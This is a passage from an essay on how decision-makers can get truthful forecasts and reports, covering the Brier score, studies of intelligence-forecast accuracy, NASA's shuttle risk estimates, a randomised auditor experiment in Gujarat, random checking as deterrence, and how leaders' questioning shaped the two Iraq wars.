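A forecast has to contain a number before anyone can score it. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and put its chance of success at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and the invasion failed.

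The commonest way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after an American meteorologist. If the event happens, count the outcome as 1, and if it doesn't, count it as 0:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Suppose an analyst believes that a missile has a 60% chance of being ready by June. If he says 60%, he expects a penalty of

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

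If he says 90% to sound more confident, he expects

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

If an analyst believes an event has probability p but states q, and the penalty is the squared error of his forecast, his expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². He can't change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second is zero only when he states what he believes. Weitzman's bonus scheme gave Soviet plant managers a similar reason to report their true capacity.

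The score deters large exaggerations much more than small ones. If the analyst believes 60%, saying 70% adds only 0.01 to his expected penalty, while saying 90% adds 0.09. The score also deters him only if he cares more about it than about the decision. A laboratory director who can win five years of funding by saying 90% may accept the penalty.

Some intelligence analysts have forecast accurately. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. In an example from a Policy Options article by one of the two researchers, analysts wrote that two countries were "very unlikely" to choose to start a war within six months, meaning a probability of 1 in 10.

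The forecasts did very well on both of the study's measures, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given an 80% chance, for example, happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster discriminates well by giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Somebody who gives every event the average rate will be well calibrated but won't discriminate at all. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

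Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warn against reading too much into the Canadian result. The analysts looked less than six months ahead in 59% of their forecasts and less than a year ahead in 96%. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy, and experts rated the questions' difficulty only after the events. The analysts were also accountable for their forecasts, unlike the experts in Tetlock's earlier research, who had done poorly on questions that often ran five years or more. The Canadian result therefore gives a principal little reason to trust a forecast of what a weapons programme will deliver in ten years.

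A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts. The researchers could translate the wording of only 2,013 into probabilities. Those were again well calibrated, but the analysts were underconfident, meaning their forecasts should have been closer to 0 or 100%. A reader who knows this can correct for it. However, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they don't know which way their analysts err.

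Past scores can also help decision-makers judge whom to believe. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some forecasters were better than others, and their skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

None of these forecasters had built the thing they were judging. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found that researchers in charge of clinical trials did much worse when they forecast their own work. On average they gave their trials a 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% did. Their forecasts scored 0.52, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, and a formula that used only the usual rate of on-time closure scored 0.14.

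Yet these researchers could partly distinguish trials that would achieve their main result from those that would not, which the base rate alone cannot do. Given one of each, they would give the successful trial the higher probability about 77% of the time. A hospital or funder could therefore use their forecasts to rank trials and the base rate to estimate how many will succeed.

### The Space Shuttle

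NASA had a base rate available for its Space Shuttle. Before the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, compared the estimates in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

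The safety officer at the launch range had reviewed the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type that helped lift the shuttle. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 4%. Feynman accepted that this included early mistakes and that mature rockets might fail only 1 time in 50. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. An official who knew nothing about engines could have seen from this record that the managers' estimate needed extraordinary evidence.

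NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the managers were right. The record doesn't prove that the risk was exactly 1 in 100, because NASA changed the design after 1986 and the risk varied between flights.

The Brier score would hardly have separated the two groups. A forecaster who said 1 in 100 before every launch would have had an average penalty of 0.0146, and one who said 1 in 100,000 would have had 0.0148. Both would have received almost the full penalty for each of the two disasters and almost none for the other 133 flights. For rare disasters, a principal learns more by comparing the number of failures a reporter's estimate implies with the number that occurred. She can also use a logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster far more heavily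 for calling something nearly impossible before it happened.

The choice of which past cases to count can determine the answer. The shuttle's managers could say that a vehicle built to carry people was unlike earlier rockets. The X-ray laser had no close precedent, but an official could still have asked how often weapons at that stage of research had entered service on time.

### Auditors the audited party neither picks nor pays

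A regulator has to know which particular factory is breaking the law, but a base rate only gives the frequency for a whole class of cases. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

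Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
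- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the engineers to some of the other plants, where auditors still worked under the old system. The auditors there reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limits, but the engineers found that only 56% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

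| Plants | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from choosing more honest auditors.

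About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits would probably have had less effect if nobody had acted on the findings.

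This is the strongest evidence for any arrangement discussed here, because random selection rules out most other explanations. But Duflo and colleagues changed all four things at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. An auditor caught by a repeat visit might still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories could choose their auditors. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could bribe an auditor it had not chosen. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped separately.

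The new system did not end false reporting, as the 39% in the table shows. Under both systems, about three plants in ten submitted no audit, often claiming that the rule did not apply to them. The experiment also lasted only two years and relied on money raised for the research. A permanent system would need its own funding, and auditors and plants would have more time to find ways around it.

### How much random checking is enough

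The repeat visits in Gujarat covered only one reading in five. A principal can deter false reports without checking all of them, as long as

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

Suppose an auditor could make 10,000 rupees from a false reading and has a 20% chance of a repeat visit that will expose it. To deter him, the penalty must exceed 50,000 rupees, which is more than his fee for the audit. Losing that fee would therefore not be enough, but losing his licence and all his future work probably would be. If the principal checked only 2% of readings, the penalty would have to exceed 500,000 rupees.

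Gujarat's old rules threatened to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. The penalty was severe, but it had little effect because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Higher pay alone may not help either. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that found higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

Random checks are especially good at catching habitual liars. An auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80% chance of escaping a repeat visit, but one who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance of avoiding any repeat visit. The reporter must not know in advance which reports the principal will check, or he will lie only in the others.

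A severe penalty can also fall on someone who reported honestly. Pollution varies from day to day, so an accurate reading may differ from another taken ten days later. The Gujarat bonus allowed for this by averaging the differences over several pollutants. Averaging is possible when an auditor takes many similar readings, but Livermore got only two useful results from the X-ray laser in five years, too few to average or to check by repeating a random sample.

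### A principal who asks good questions and tolerates bad news

Even a good auditor looks only at what the leader told him to measure, so the leader learns much of what he needs to know only if a subordinate decides to mention it.

A leader who punishes bad news can't rely on good news, because officers who know of a flaw in his plan will keep quiet about it. Asking for candour isn't enough to change this, because officers judge the risk of speaking by what happened to the last person who did. Saddam Hussein asked for candour in 1982, then had the minister who offered it killed.

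A leader must also understand the subject well enough to notice what is missing. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017) compares two American presidents who had many of the same advisers when they went to war with Iraq. George H. W. Bush, who fought the 1991 war, had been an envoy to China, ambassador to the United Nations, director of the CIA and vice-president. His son George W. Bush, who ordered the 2003 invasion, had almost no foreign policy experience.

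In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked for a briefing on how the United States might attack Iraqi forces. His defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and his senior military adviser, Colin Powell, first questioned the plan at length themselves and judged parts of it unwise. Cheney concluded that an attack with the troops then in place would be very risky and that the president had to know this. When Bush heard the briefing the next day, he also asked many questions and decided that the army wasn't ready.

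When the younger Bush heard the final plan for the invasion of Iraq on 5 March 2003, he asked what would happen after the war. General Tommy Franks, the commander, told him that "lord mayors" would take charge of the main towns. Bush seemed satisfied, and hardly anyone pursued the matter. By then Cheney was vice-president, and he and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had great freedom to shape policy. Saunders argues that the planners never tested their optimistic assumptions about the occupation.

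On this account, a knowledgeable leader improves reports because advisers who expect good questions look for the answers in advance, as Cheney and Powell did. Research on accountability, which Saunders cites, finds that people criticise their own work more when their audience is both powerful and well informed. A good briefing can't make up for inexperience, because an inexperienced leader doesn't know what it has left out. Saunders also expects advisers to give such a leader proposals that sound more certain than they are, and expects the leader to sideline people who disagree.

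Two wars are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the American government more fearful, and Iraq had decayed since 1991. Saunders acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of inexperience from those of hawkish views. Many details come from journalists' interviews with participants, who had reason to blame the president or one another once the occupation had gone badly. Still, because so many of the same people advised both presidents, the difference between the two wars cannot be explained simply by the elder Bush having had better advisers.

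A leader's experience can also silence advisers. One scholar of the elder Bush's decisions suggests that his knowledge may have intimidated advisers who fundamentally disagreed with him, and Powell struggled in 1990 to get his doubts about using force heard. Saddam had ruled for more than two decades and considered himself an expert on America, and nobody dared to correct him. Experience in one field does not carry over well to another either, so a president who knows foreign policy may be as easy to mislead about a laser as any other layman.

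A leader can learn some of this ability in office. By 2007, when George W. Bush was deciding whether to send more troops to Iraq, he questioned his military and civilian advisers much more closely than he had earlier, listened to outside experts and overruled powerful opponents of the idea.

Decision-makers can tolerate bad news and still penalise false reports. The Gujarat auditors earned less if their readings were inaccurate, whether those readings made a factory look clean or dirty. But leaders often penalise only the most recent kind of mistake. According to Tetlock and Mellers, the easiest response for intelligence analysts is to warn more readily after politicians attack them for missing an event, and less readily after an outcry over a false alarm. Neither change makes them better at telling a real threat from a harmless one.
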